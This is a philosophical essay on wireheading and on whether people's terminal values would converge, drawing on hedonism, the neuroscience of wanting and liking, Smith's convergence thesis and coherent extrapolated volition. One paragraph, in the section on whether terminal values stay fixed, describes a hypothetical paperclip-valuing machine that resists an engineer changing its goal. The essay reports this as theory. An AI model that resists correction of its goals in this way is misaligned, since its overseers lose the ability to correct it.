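In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, the philosopher Neil Sinhababu accepts that people often misread their own motives, but holds that they are much better at noticing what an experience is like. Even philosophers who distrust introspection concede that people can tell when they are in serious pain. Sinhababu thinks that someone enjoying a meal can notice that the experience is good, just as someone looking at a lemon can notice that the yellow they experience is bright.

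The rest of the argument is meant to show that we know of no other values. Sinhababu begins with an example of moral disagreement from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus's son hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. The poem treats this as part of a happy ending. Sinhababu assumes that at least one side in any moral disagreement is in error, so widespread disagreement means widespread error, and the usual ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable. He concludes that we should give up the beliefs they produce, but that we can keep the belief that pleasure is good, because it comes from noticing what our experiences are like. If someone thinks his sexual pleasures are bad, Sinhababu attributes the belief to guilt or disgust, which are less reliable.

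This argument concerns what is good, not what people want, so it helps defenders of wireheading less than they might hope. If it succeeds, pleasure may be the only thing we can know to be worth pursuing, even for someone who has never cared much about it. This could support a single verdict without shared terminal values. Sinhababu's argument requires people to disagree about fundamental moral questions, and he rejects the idea that they mostly share values and dispute the facts. He thinks racists often believe falsehoods about other races because of their moral views, rather than the reverse. Whether his opening assumption holds for self-directed acts is also in dispute. If a person who wireheads and a person who refuses can both be right for themselves, their disagreement is not evidence of error.

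Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, disputes the step from noticing how pleasure feels to knowing that it is valuable. He accepts that pleasure is good and that our conviction of this is unusually strong, but denies that introspection gives this conviction special support. He argues that if goodness is something over and above the natural world, noticing a feeling, which is part of that world, does not give us access to goodness. We would have the same feelings and moral opinions even if eating bricks were good instead. If goodness is a natural property, we still have to find out which one the word "good" refers to, and we cannot do that just by knowing one candidate well.

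Sinhababu proposes that "good" refers to the states of affairs that feelings such as hope and delight represent accurately, and he compares the discovery that goodness is pleasure with the discovery that water is H₂O. But this theory needs its own defence, which introspection does not provide. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he adds a second argument, which starts from the premise that a thing is good only if it should please every possible being capable of moral perception. Someone who thinks that values vary would reject that premise.

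Other philosophers deny that pleasure is good in itself. Bloomfield argues in *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure* that pleasure and pain have only instrumental value, which depends on circumstances and comes from their evolutionary function. This conflicts with most people's intuition that agony would be bad even if it served no function, and it would take strong counterexamples to overturn that intuition.

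David Pearce, a British philosopher who hopes to abolish suffering through biotechnology, connects the ethical claim with the psychological one. In the forum posts that make up HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he describes how conditioning, indoctrination and electrodes in the brain's reward centres might create a person who values paperclips above everything. To this person, paperclips would seem valuable in themselves. But they would stop mattering to him if a surgeon cut the connections between his pleasure centres and the parts of his brain that represent paperclips, or if a doctor blocked the relevant chemicals. Pearce concludes that the paperclips' value was derivative, and he holds that agony and bliss don't depend on anything further in this way. He also knows of no evidence that anyone fails to enjoy a drug that fully activates the opioid receptors in the brain's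 pleasure centres.

Pearce's example makes it plausible that people cannot care about anything without a working system for pleasure and pain, but it does not follow that pleasure is what they care about. A man whose optic nerves were cut would lose his interest in looking at paintings, but that would not mean he had only ever been interested in his optic nerves.

### Wanting and liking

By the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that the common reward in food, sex and drugs was pleasure produced by dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge recall that they believed this too. But repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine produced pleasure, addicts would come to enjoy their drugs more and could manage with smaller doses, which no one thought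 was true of addiction.

In experiments on rats, researchers judge how much a rat enjoys a taste by its facial reactions, and how much it wants the taste by the effort it will make to get it. *On the physiology of jouissance*, which reviews this research from a psychoanalytic perspective, reports that interfering with dopamine left rats' positive facial reactions to sugar unchanged. In humans, raising dopamine activity is not enough to produce pleasure. Commenters in the 2011 thread already knew of these results, and one cited nicotine addiction as an example of wanting something without enjoying it.

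Berridge's 2018 review, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, attributes wanting to a large and robust system that uses dopamine. Liking depends on a smaller, much more easily disrupted system, made up of a few small "hotspots" that can intensify the pleasure of a sweet taste. Berridge thinks this may be one reason why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a review from July 2026, also describes the two circuits as overlapping but distinct, and reports that the drive to eat can grow without a matching increase in enjoyment.

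Ordinary desire may be different from an urge triggered by a cue. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, Berridge and Robinson write "wanting" in quotation marks for the urge that a cue such as the smell of bread sets off, and use the plain word for a desire with an explicit goal. A man who has given up smoking feels the urge when he sees a cigarette, but his considered desire is not to smoke.

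The defender defined reward as any enjoyable feeling, which is liking. Much of the evidence that reward explains behaviour concerns what animals will work for, which is wanting. So even if reward learning explained everything people do, that would not show that they do it all for enjoyment. Pearce himself notes that blocking the dopamine system and stimulating the opioid hotspots could produce bliss without desire, and that doing the reverse could produce desire without pleasure.

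A defender of wireheading could still say that liking is the real terminal value and that wanting is an unreliable guide to it. This view is coherent, and many people who regret an addiction would agree with part of it. But then what people pursue, which is the main evidence for the premise, would no longer show what they value, and the defender has already dismissed what people say they value.

### Electrodes in rats and people

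According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment began when Olds noticed by chance that a rat with an electrode in its brain kept going back to the place in an open field where it had received stimulation. The researchers quickly built an apparatus that let the rat switch on the current itself, and the rat worked energetically and persistently to do so. X-rays suggested that the electrode's tip was in or near the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain, but nobody confirmed this definitively.

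Later experiments found that rats press a lever especially vigorously for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the reward system. *Dopamine and Beyond* reports that they choose it over food and water. A recent burst of stimulation also makes them more eager for the next one. This looks more like craving than satisfaction, since a rat that has just eaten its fill is usually less interested in food.

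In earlier experiments, rats had to choose between eating and pressing a lever for electrical brain stimulation, and some kept choosing the stimulation until they starved. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* challenges the conclusion that the reward simply overrides the need to eat. The researchers implanted electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle on both sides of rats' brains and ran a continuous current for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but this stopped within one to three weeks, and they then gained weight steadily while the current was still on. The researchers regard this as a clear refutation of the older view. It does show that stimulation alone need not stop a rat from eating. But these rats received the current whatever they did, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that some rats will choose stimulation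 over food until they starve.

The evidence from humans is sparse. Taylor (2012), in *Wireheading*, recounts that the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes in the brains of 26 people at Tulane University between 1950 and 1952. In 1972 Heath and a colleague described a later patient, a young man known as B-19, who had a button that sent current into his septal area. He pressed it up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him. Heath believed B-19 felt overwhelming euphoria. Berridge points out that the published reports never quote B-19 as saying it felt good. They describe sexual arousal and a strong urge to press again, which would fit wanting without much liking.

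*Wirehead Hedonism*, a web page that argues for wireheading, claims that only depressed or deeply unhappy people compulsively stimulate themselves with brain electrodes. If so, the urge to use them depends on a person's condition. But doctors have implanted these electrodes in very few people, nearly all of them ill, so there is no healthy group to compare them with.

These experiments show that direct stimulation can take over an animal's behaviour, and probably a person's, but they don't show that it gives the animal or the person what they value most.

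### Two learners with the same rule

Even if there were a single reward, it is not obvious that it would be the terminal value of an agent that learns from it.

Two hypothetical learners face the same options, A and B, which both always give a reward of 1. Each learner keeps an estimate of each option's reward, starting at 0. After trying an option, it moves that option's estimate halfway towards the reward it received. It always picks the option with the higher estimate, or picks at random if the estimates are equal.

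The first learner happens to try A, so its estimate for A rises to 0.5 while its estimate for B stays at 0, and so it picks A again. The second learner happens to start with B.

| Tries so far | First learner: A | First learner: B | Second learner: A | Second learner: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |

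After *n* tries, the estimate for the chosen option is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is always above 0. The first learner will therefore always choose A and the second will always choose B, even though they follow the same rule and both options give the same reward.

If reward is the terminal value, both learners share it, and each falsely believes that the option it has never tried is worth nothing. Correcting these beliefs would leave both learners indifferent between A and B. If a third option, C, gave a reward of 10, both ought to switch to it and would be mistaken not to, which is a simple version of the defender's argument for wireheading.

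But suppose the learner that chooses A has acquired a terminal value for A itself, and the other learner has done the same with its own choice. Then their terminal values differ because of an accident in their early experience. Neither is making a mistake by sticking to its choice, and learning that C yields 10 gives neither a reason to switch. So the argument for convergence works on one description of the learners and fails on the other, though both descriptions fit everything the learners have done so far.

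The first description is more natural for learners this simple, because their estimates are only forecasts of reward. Even so, their behaviour could mislead an observer. If A stopped giving any reward, the first learner's estimate for A would fall from about 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, but would never quite reach 0. The learner would keep choosing A without any reward, as though it valued A for its own sake. If A instead gave a reward of −0.1 each time, the estimate would drop below 0 after four more tries and the learner would switch to B. To tell which description was right, an observer would have to change the rewards and watch what the learner did.

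People are harder to classify because they also know what to expect. A woman may have become fond of a friend because she enjoyed his company. Years later he has dementia, and she keeps visiting him even though she knows the visits will make her sad. The defender would have to find some other reward, such as relief from guilt, while her own explanation is that she now cares about him.

One participant in *why no wireheading* thought that people commonly come to value for their own sake things they first wanted as means, and that this was why his own intuition rejected wireheading. He agreed that an imitation of the pleasure of good food is as good as the original, because he wanted only the pleasure. But he had come to value knowledge, strength and social skill for themselves, after first wanting them as means to other things. A device could make him delight in strength he did not have, but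 he would still be weak. If he was right about himself, people can begin with similar rewards and end up with different terminal values, depending on which means they came to rely on.

### Whether terminal values stay fixed

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that agents generally have a reason to protect their final goals. Their argument was about artificial agents but applies to any agent that plans ahead. Suppose a machine that values paperclips expects to make 1,000 of them if its goal stays the same, and 10 if an engineer changes its goal to pencils. Because it judges these outcomes by its current goal, it tries to prevent the change. Tomasik expects artificial agents to protect their goals more carefully than humans do, partly because they could store their goals in an exact digital form.

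Hibbard found the same reasoning in himself. He says he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he foresees that the drug would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, both of which he cares about now. Someone with several terminal values could refuse wireheading for the same reason, even if he was certain to be glad afterwards.

The argument shows that agents have a reason to resist changes in their goals, but not that they will succeed. To succeed, an agent must see the change coming and be able to stop it, and people often can do neither. Bostrom also recognised that people sometimes knowingly accept such a change. Someone who doesn't care much for children may decide to have one, expecting to love that child for its own sake once it is born.

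Other evidence of change in humans is common but harder to interpret. Someone who switches from preferring chocolate ice cream to preferring vanilla may have valued enjoyment all along. An addict's urges grow stronger, but he may never endorse them. The twin studies suggest that experience shapes people's priorities, but they don't show whether it changes their ends or only their means. New parents are a better example. Most would refuse to exchange their baby for another that would give them as much joy, which is hard to explain if they value only joy.

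The goslings of the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, which Pearce mentions, are a living counterpart to the "something maximizer". They became attached to Lorenz because he was the first moving thing they saw after hatching, and such an attachment is hard to change once formed. If human terminal values form this way, two people could have equally stable values that differ permanently.

Even if terminal values were fixed, that would support the claim that they converge only if people's values already agreed. A paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser that both protect their goals will never come to agree. People who differ can converge only if their values change or were the same underneath from the start.

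Simplicity doesn't guarantee agreement either, and complexity does not rule it out. A discussion from December 2025 under *when does competition lead to recognisable values* contains an example of the second point. One commenter argued that evolution could have given intelligent social animals a very different set of drives from ours, as different as a crab's leg is from a mouse's, though such animals would no longer be human. That would make human values complicated and in large part accidental, and yet they could still be common to all humans. The four possibilities are:

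| | The same in everyone | Different from person to person |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Everyone values only his own enjoyment. | One person values only enjoyment and another values only scientific discovery. |
| **Complex** | Everyone values enjoyment, family, status and knowledge, and gives each the same weight. | Everyone values these four things, but some would give up much more enjoyment for knowledge than others would. |

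## Whether full information and sound reasoning would produce agreement

Some of the differences in people's values could come from false beliefs or bad reasoning. If all the differences did, people who made no mistakes would want the same things, whatever they had wanted at the start. The philosopher Michael Smith defended a view of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). His claim covered every possible rational agent, including any with nothing like a human brain, while the defender of wireheading spoke only of humans.

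### Smith's two claims

Smith distinguishes two kinds of reason. A *motivating reason* is a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, that explains why someone acted. A *normative reason* is a consideration that justifies an action. A man who poisons his aunt for her money has a motivating reason, but nothing may justify what he did. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, picks out two claims that Smith makes about normative reasons:

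- There are normative reasons only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires.
- We can have some confidence that they would converge.

Smith made the existence of reasons depend on agreement because he wanted to explain how morality could be objective and still move people to act. He held that we have reason to do whatever we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, which connects reasons with motivation. But if fully rational people wanted different things, right and wrong would vary with their desires, so he required those desires to converge.

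For Smith (2024), convergence requires more than agreement among the people who happen to exist. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith imagines that everyone alive wants only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. They would all agree, but in another possible world everyone would agree on something else, and the moral facts there would be different. So even if the defender of wireheading was right that all humans have the same built-in values, this would not be convergence in Smith's sense.

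### The ideal adviser

Smith adapted his account of full rationality from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A fully rational agent

- has no false beliefs,
- has all relevant true beliefs, and
- deliberates correctly.

Williams's best-known example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol because he believes the bottle in front of him contains gin. He wants to drink what is in the bottle but has no reason to, since he would not want to if he knew it was petrol.

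Correct deliberation includes finding means to one's ends, imagining the options vividly, and working out what would satisfy a vague desire, such as the desire for an entertaining evening. Smith added that the agent must not be depressed or apathetic, and that her desires must form a coherent and unified set. He thought the search for coherence did more than anything else to change what people want for its own sake. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, gives an example that favours Smith. Two people want their friends to flourish but have no such desire for strangers. When they try to make their desires coherent, neither can find a difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, and both come to want everyone to flourish.

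The ideal version of a person advises him, and he should not always do what it would do. Smith describes a man who wants only pleasure and the absence of pain. An apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than a chocolate, so his ideal self would eat the apple. But if the actual man could resist the chocolate only by pinching himself hard, and the pain would outweigh the extra pleasure, his ideal self would want him to eat the chocolate.

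None of these conditions requires the agent to want anything in particular. If failing to care about suffering were irrational by definition, all rational agents would care about it, but Hubin points out that this would secure agreement too easily. For the same reason, the "relevant true beliefs" cannot include beliefs about what is valuable.

Hubin accepts that new information can change intrinsic desires as well as instrumental ones. A man who wants the thrill of dangerous sports for its own sake may try to rid himself of that desire when he learns that he is frightening his family, because he cares more about their peace of mind. Another man, who wants his own happiness for its own sake, may find that this makes people think him selfish and distrust him, which makes him unhappy. He may then try to care less about his happiness in order to be happier. In both cases the information has this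 effect only because of something else the man wants, so someone who didn't mind frightening his family could learn the same fact and carry on.

### What agents would have to agree about

Two people can want the same thing in different senses. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we want the same outcome. If we each want the larger slice for ourselves, we want incompatible outcomes, but our desires still match in one sense. Philosophers call this shared content *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". Sobel explains that Smith's convergence is agreement in *de se* content. For example, if all fully rational agents wanted only their own pleasure, they would have converged, although each would want a different person to be pleased.

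A claim that people would agree must also specify how general the agreement is. Two people might share a desire to play one particular Rolling Stones album at full volume, or only a desire to hear some music. Perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life and avoid mistakes, but that would not help anyone decide whether to accept a pleasure machine. If nobody fixes the level of generality in advance, a defender of convergence can recast any disagreement as agreement by describing it more vaguely.

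Sobel contrasts this with a much weaker kind of agreement, in which everyone agrees about what each person has reason to do. Anna and Ben might agree, for example, that Ben has reason to wirehead and Anna does not. People can agree in this way however much their wants differ, so someone who thinks that terminal values vary can accept this kind of agreement and would expect to find it among well-informed people.

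### Tastes and personal ideals

Differences in taste may be compatible with convergence, even though more information would not make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith replied to this objection that his preference for beer over wine is one of the circumstances in which he chooses. He can agree that if he preferred wine, the good wine at the local bar would be a reason for him to go there. A beer drinker and a wine drinker may therefore share a conditional desire about what to drink, given what they like.

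Sobel counts this as a strength of Smith's theory, because accounting for tastes had been one of the clearest advantages of the rival *Humean* view, named after David Hume. On that view, a person's reasons depend on what that person would want after proper deliberation, and other people may rightly end up with different desires and reasons.

But Smith's reply works only for tastes, and Sobel uses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals to show that not all preferences are tastes. A *taste* is a preference one would be content to lack or to see changed. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. An *ideal* is a preference one would want to follow even if one stopped caring about it. Gibbard wants not to be cruel, even in a situation where he would want to be.

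Suppose two people consider what they want to happen if they come to prefer a pleasure machine to everything else. One treats the preference as a taste and wants to have the machine in that case. The other has an ideal of living in the real world and wants to stay out of the machine even then. They want different things for the same circumstances, including the same preference, so Smith's reply about beer and wine does not remove their disagreement.

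Sobel sees two ways fully rational agents could still converge. First, they might treat every preference as a taste, and so want to satisfy whatever preferences they had in a given situation. But a Humean could accept this kind of convergence, and Smith presented his theory as anti-Humean. The second way would require the agents to agree on which preferences are ideals and on the ideals themselves.

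Convergence on a single verdict would require agreement about more than morality. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about clothes, but they don't think that others are immoral or irrational for dressing badly. Gibbard calls an ideal like this *existential*. It is a choice of what kind of person to be, and the person who makes it believes that reason does not dictate it. If Smith's theory is right, either that belief is false or a fully rational person would give up the ideal. Since fully rational people have no false beliefs, Sobel concludes that they would have no existential ideals.

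Self-directed acts are the hardest case for convergence. One can argue against cruelty by pointing to what happens to the victim. But a woman who would accept less enjoyment in order to live in contact with reality is not harming anyone or telling anyone else how to live. It is hard to think of an argument that would oblige her to give up this ideal, or a contented hedonist to adopt it. Smith's case for convergence rests mainly on the history of moral argument and does not include one.

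### Three ways to reason well and still disagree

Hubin's objections concern the process of reasoning itself. He imagines one person who wants others to flourish for its own sake, and another who wants them to suffer and die for its own sake. Each learns all the facts and deliberates as long as they like about how to unify their own desires. Hubin sees no reason to think they would ever agree.

There may be no such people, or some may exist who also have other desires that an argument could appeal to. But then the agreement would come from a lucky fact about human nature rather than from reason. That would still help the defender of wireheading somewhat, who needs agreement only among humans, though Hubin is very pessimistic about that as well.

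Good reasoning could also drive people further apart. Hubin imagines that he wants a slightly more progressive income tax than you do. As you both learn the facts and look for principles that make sense of your views, he comes to want a radically egalitarian society and you come to want a laissez-faire one.

Even people who start with the same desires could end up with different ones. Just as many scientific theories can account for any finite set of observations, many general desires can unify a given set of particular ones. Hubin calls one set of desires an *admissible successor* to another if an agent could get from the old set to the new one by correcting false beliefs, gaining relevant true ones and deliberating correctly. His *underdetermination thesis*, which he thinks is almost certainly true, is that at least one set of desires has more than one admissible successor.

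An invented example shows how underdetermination could affect a choice about one's own life. A retired woman likes identifying birds, repairing old clocks and hearing news of her friends. She looks for a more general desire that makes sense of all three. A desire to enjoy herself and a desire to understand the world around her fit her life equally well. If she settles on enjoyment, she has a reason to accept a machine that would give her more of it, but if she settles on understanding, she has a reason to refuse. In this example, there is no fact, before she deliberates, about which of the two her ideal self would want.

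Real people may be less open to this than the example suggests. If the woman would lose all interest in the birds on learning that they were recordings, her general desire has to fit that reaction too, which counts against enjoyment as the answer. People have a great many such reactions, but not necessarily enough to single out one answer in every case.

Hubin also questions why a more systematic set of desires should be better. Someone who wants strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines, could make his desires more systematic by wanting all the berries and none of the citrus fruit. It is hard to see what mistake he would be correcting. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, also denies that rational deliberation requires people to make their desires systematic. If this is right, Smith loses the part of the procedure he relied on most. Smith still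 holds that some intrinsic desires, though not necessarily all, can be criticized for lacking generality, coherence or unity.

### The record of moral argument

Smith's evidence for convergence was that, historically, moral argument has tended to bring people into agreement. He thought the best explanation was that they were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that reason can discover. Dalsotto (2018), in *Is convergence in desires possible?*, sets out Smith's supporting points. People who disagree about some moral questions agree about many others, as shown by their shared use of words such as "courage" and "brutality", which both describe and evaluate. People in the past settled disputes that had seemed as deadlocked as ours, partly by argument. And some disputes persist because people have not debated them freely and rationally.

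Sobel replies that much past agreement had other causes. The arguments often contained factual and logical mistakes. Their audiences often could not object, or had grown up with much the same moral vocabulary as the speaker. Some speakers were also persuasive for reasons unrelated to the strength of their arguments. If a conquered people adopts its rulers' views on marriage within three generations, the resulting agreement is no evidence that reason favours those views.

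The record would support Smith only if it contained cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and sound reasoning. Even those cases would show only what actual humans do, while Smith's claim covers all possible agents. Sobel remarks that if the claim covered only actual people, we could make our own views right by killing everyone who disagreed.

Smith also sympathised with the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that belief in gods had prevented the free development of moral reasoning and that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage. This is a reason to keep hoping for agreement, but it weakens Smith's evidence. If religious authority produced much of the agreement in the past, that agreement is weak evidence of what people would conclude without such authority.

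The record is also about morality, which mostly concerns how people treat one another. Even if argument alone had persuaded everyone that slavery is wrong, it might not be able to persuade everyone to give pleasure the same weight in their own lives.

### Whether reasons require agreement

Smith's other claim was that if rational agents would not converge, nobody has any normative reasons. He argued for this partly by comparing reasons with truth and entailment. If I say that one statement implies another and you deny it, one of us is wrong. But if "reason" meant "reason relative to my desires" when I used it and "reason relative to your desires" when you did, we would be talking about different things, like two people from cultures with different manners arguing about whether a gesture is polite. Smith also argued that a desire is arbitrary if a rational person might just as well have lacked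 it, and that arbitrary desires have no authority.

On shared meaning, Sobel replies that two Humeans can argue about whether Maria has reason to take a job in Oslo. They are disagreeing about what she would want if she deliberated properly, and either of them can be wrong, just as they can be wrong about how red wine affects the body. On the Humean view, Maria's reasons are the same no matter who is discussing them, because they depend on Maria.

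Sobel's reply about arbitrary desires is that a person who likes chocolate ice cream better than vanilla has a reason to choose chocolate, whatever other rational agents would want. Suppose someone follows Smith's whole procedure without a mistake and then discovers that other rational agents have ended up with different desires. Smith's theory implies that she has no reason to avoid pain or to choose an ice cream she likes over one that disgusts her, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously.

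A more cautious version of the theory would require agreement only about the option in question. Disagreement about art would then not affect anyone's reason to avoid pain. But the chocolate lover would still lose her reason to choose chocolate if some possible rational agent would not want to indulge the same taste in her position. That agent's desires seem irrelevant to her choice.

Sobel's objection seems to defeat the claim that all reasons require convergence, though moral reasons might still require it. Dalsotto points out that if rational agents would not converge, Smith's theory implies that every claim that someone has a normative reason is false. Hubin thinks it far more plausible that some reasons depend on what a particular agent wants. If he is right, a person who refuses wireheading does not need to show that every rational agent would refuse it too.

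### Kant's view and Street's eccentrics

Immanuel Kant held that reason can set some ends without help from desire. According to Kant, the only actions we can consistently will as a universal law are those that treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. If so, every rational agent has at least one end in common, whatever else they want. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, traces Smith's idea of systematic justification to John Rawls and Christine Korsgaard, two later philosophers in the Kantian tradition. They hold that anyone who claims to have a reason must in principle be able to justify that claim to all other agents. Someone who wants others to suffer might have perfectly orderly desires and still fail to justify them to his victims.

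It is hard to show that reasoning itself commits everyone to this. The man who wants others to suffer can ask why he should justify himself to them. Smith, who believes Kant's conclusion or something close to it, admits that he does not understand the argument well enough to evaluate it.

Sharon Street takes the opposite side in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", whose values are very strange but fit together perfectly. One example is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who enjoys torturing people and has made no mistake of fact or logic. Street, who calls her position Humean constructivism, holds that a person's reasons for action depend on what that person values, and that valuing things does not in itself commit anyone to particular values. An ideally coherent Caligula would therefore have reason to torture people, though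 everyone else could have excellent reasons to stop him. Maclure defends a version of Humean constructivism against both Kantian constructivism and moral realism in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*.

Her title refers to a case of Parfit's, in which a man cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he does not care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, although the man has no false beliefs.

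*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, describes one of her two interpretations of the case. The man is indifferent to suffering on a Tuesday only while that Tuesday is in the future. His preferences change at midnight, and when Tuesday arrives he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. His earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, which may explain much of our feeling that he is irrational, since he is hurting his later self, who will object. If he did not mind the agony on Tuesday either, he would be very odd, but it would be harder to say what he was doing wrong.

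Caligula is a difficult example for Street because most people feel he must be making some mistake. A harmless eccentric is much easier to accept. Someone who, after full reflection, still wants to spend his life counting blades of grass may be missing a great deal, but he is not obviously irrational.

### Smith's change of mind

In 2024, thirty years after *The Moral Problem*, Smith wrote that his earlier argument for convergence fails. He had expected people to adjust their moral principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fitted together, a state called *reflective equilibrium*. As argument changed their beliefs about what was desirable, their desires would change too, and ideal reasoners would end up with the same desires.

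Reasoning produces conclusions only as good as its premises. Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Shinger ends up as a utilitarian and Shcanlon as a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that people could agree on. Each has considered the other's premises and rejected them on grounds that satisfy him. Smith could not say that the ideal reasoner is whichever of them started from true premises about what is desirable, because his theory defined what is desirable as whatever ideal reasoners would converge on. In 1994 he tried to exclude bad reasoners by accusing them of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now accepts that he could not identify either fault without assuming which conclusions were correct.

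Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of things come with a standard for ranking their members. A good parasite, for example, is one that succeeds in getting nourishment from its host, and we can say this without approving of parasites. An agent is something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Smith argues that the best agents reliably do what they have normative reason to do, in any circumstances and not by luck.

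Several things can prevent an agent from doing this. He may be too weak-willed to do what he thinks best, so an ideal agent needs self-control. His desires may also change, like those of the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, so that what he does today ruins what he will want tomorrow. And other agents may get in his way. Smith argues that ideal agents would be less vulnerable to these last two problems if they all had two intrinsic desires:

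- that everyone should have the capacities to gain knowledge and to satisfy their desires, and
- that they themselves should not interfere with anyone's use of these capacities, unless that person is interfering with others.

A Humean could imagine an ideal agent who happened to want to help others and not interfere with them, but could not criticise an agent who lacked these desires. Smith thinks the desires are part of what makes an agent ideal. If he is right, every possible ideal agent has them, and everyone has a reason to help others and not to interfere with them, whatever else they want.

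This convergence is much more limited than the one Smith defended in 1994, when he argued that all rational agents would converge. He now thinks that people's other reasons depend on whatever intrinsic desires they happen to have, and that he was wrong to find this worrying. Even in an ideal world, different agents might choose to live in very different ways. So on many self-directed choices, he now agrees with those who think that terminal values can rightly differ.

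Smith's argument may still bear on wireheading, which he does not discuss. The desire not to interfere with anyone covers one's own future self. If a device left its user permanently unable to learn anything or pursue any goal, it would destroy capacities that, according to Smith, every ideal agent wants people to have. That seems to give everyone a reason not to use it. But Smith says that the content and weight of the reasons to help, not to interfere and otherwise to do as one likes are extremely vague, so we cannot conclude from his argument whether this reason would outweigh a strong desire for the device.

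It is also unclear why reliability should count in favour of a theory of reasons. If a theory said that people had reason to do only what they found easy, its ideal agents would hardly ever fail, but that wouldn't make the theory plausible. Smith uses reliability to choose between theories that explain equally much with equally few assumptions. A Humean could reply that the theories are not equal, because Smith's attributes reasons to people who would have no desire to act on them even after full reflection. Smith defers the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

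Howard, writing in the same journal issue, defends a different way of saving convergence. He starts from the special reason that parents have to save their own children, which Smith accepted in 1994. Suppose two children are drowning, both parents are present, and there is only one life preserver. If ideal agents all want what is most desirable, then either the two rescues are equally desirable and neither parent has a special reason to save their own child, or one rescue is more desirable and one of the parents lacks such a reason. Saying that both parents want "to save my child" does not help, because only one of them can get what they want.

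Howard's solution is that an aim can be more or less worthy of desire depending on how the agent thinks of it. A doctor who does not know that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug might reasonably prefer to prescribe one over the other. In the same way, "saving my child" and "saving that child" can be different aims even when they refer to the same rescue, and the first is more worthy of pursuit. Everyone can agree on this, but each parent can adopt only their own version of that aim. So agents could agree completely about which aims are valuable and still have reason to do incompatible things.

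The same could be true of aims that concern only oneself. Everyone might agree that "knowing the truth about my own life" is a worthy aim, though each person can pursue it only for himself. But people who disagree about wireheading may also disagree about whether this aim is worth more than "enjoying my own life". Howard's proposal gives no reason to think they would come to agree.

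## Whether people would agree after long reflection

Even if Hubin is right that reason would not lead every possible mind to the same desires, humans might still come to agree because they have similar brains, bodies and childhoods. To test this directly, we would have to let people learn and think for as long as they liked and then ask what they wanted. Nobody can run that experiment, but several writers have tried to predict its result.

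### Coherent extrapolated volition

One description of such reflection comes from a proposal about artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that a machine powerful enough to shape humanity's future should do what people would want under better conditions, not what they ask for now. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. There is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what a person wants in this sense their *volition*. To extrapolate it is to work out what the person would choose after certain changes. For humanity as a whole, he asks what people would want if they

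- knew more,
- thought faster,
- were more like the people they wish they were, and
- had spent longer growing up together.

The wish to be a better person can change the result of reflection even when facts about the outside world do not. Suppose Fred hates Steve and decides to kill him. He tells himself that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who does not hate. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

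Yudkowsky included growing up together in his account of reflection because people form their values around other people, not alone. But people who grow up together also influence each other, so if they ended up agreeing, we could not tell whether they had shared terminal values from the start or had picked them up from one another.

Yudkowsky does not assume that the extrapolated wishes would agree. The word "coherent" in "coherent extrapolated volition" means that the machine should act only where they do. A wish counts for more when many people hold it strongly and consistently and few strongly oppose it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. He also trusts an extrapolation less the harder it would be to explain to the person as they are now, and he requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring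 it about. Suppose our distant, much wiser selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

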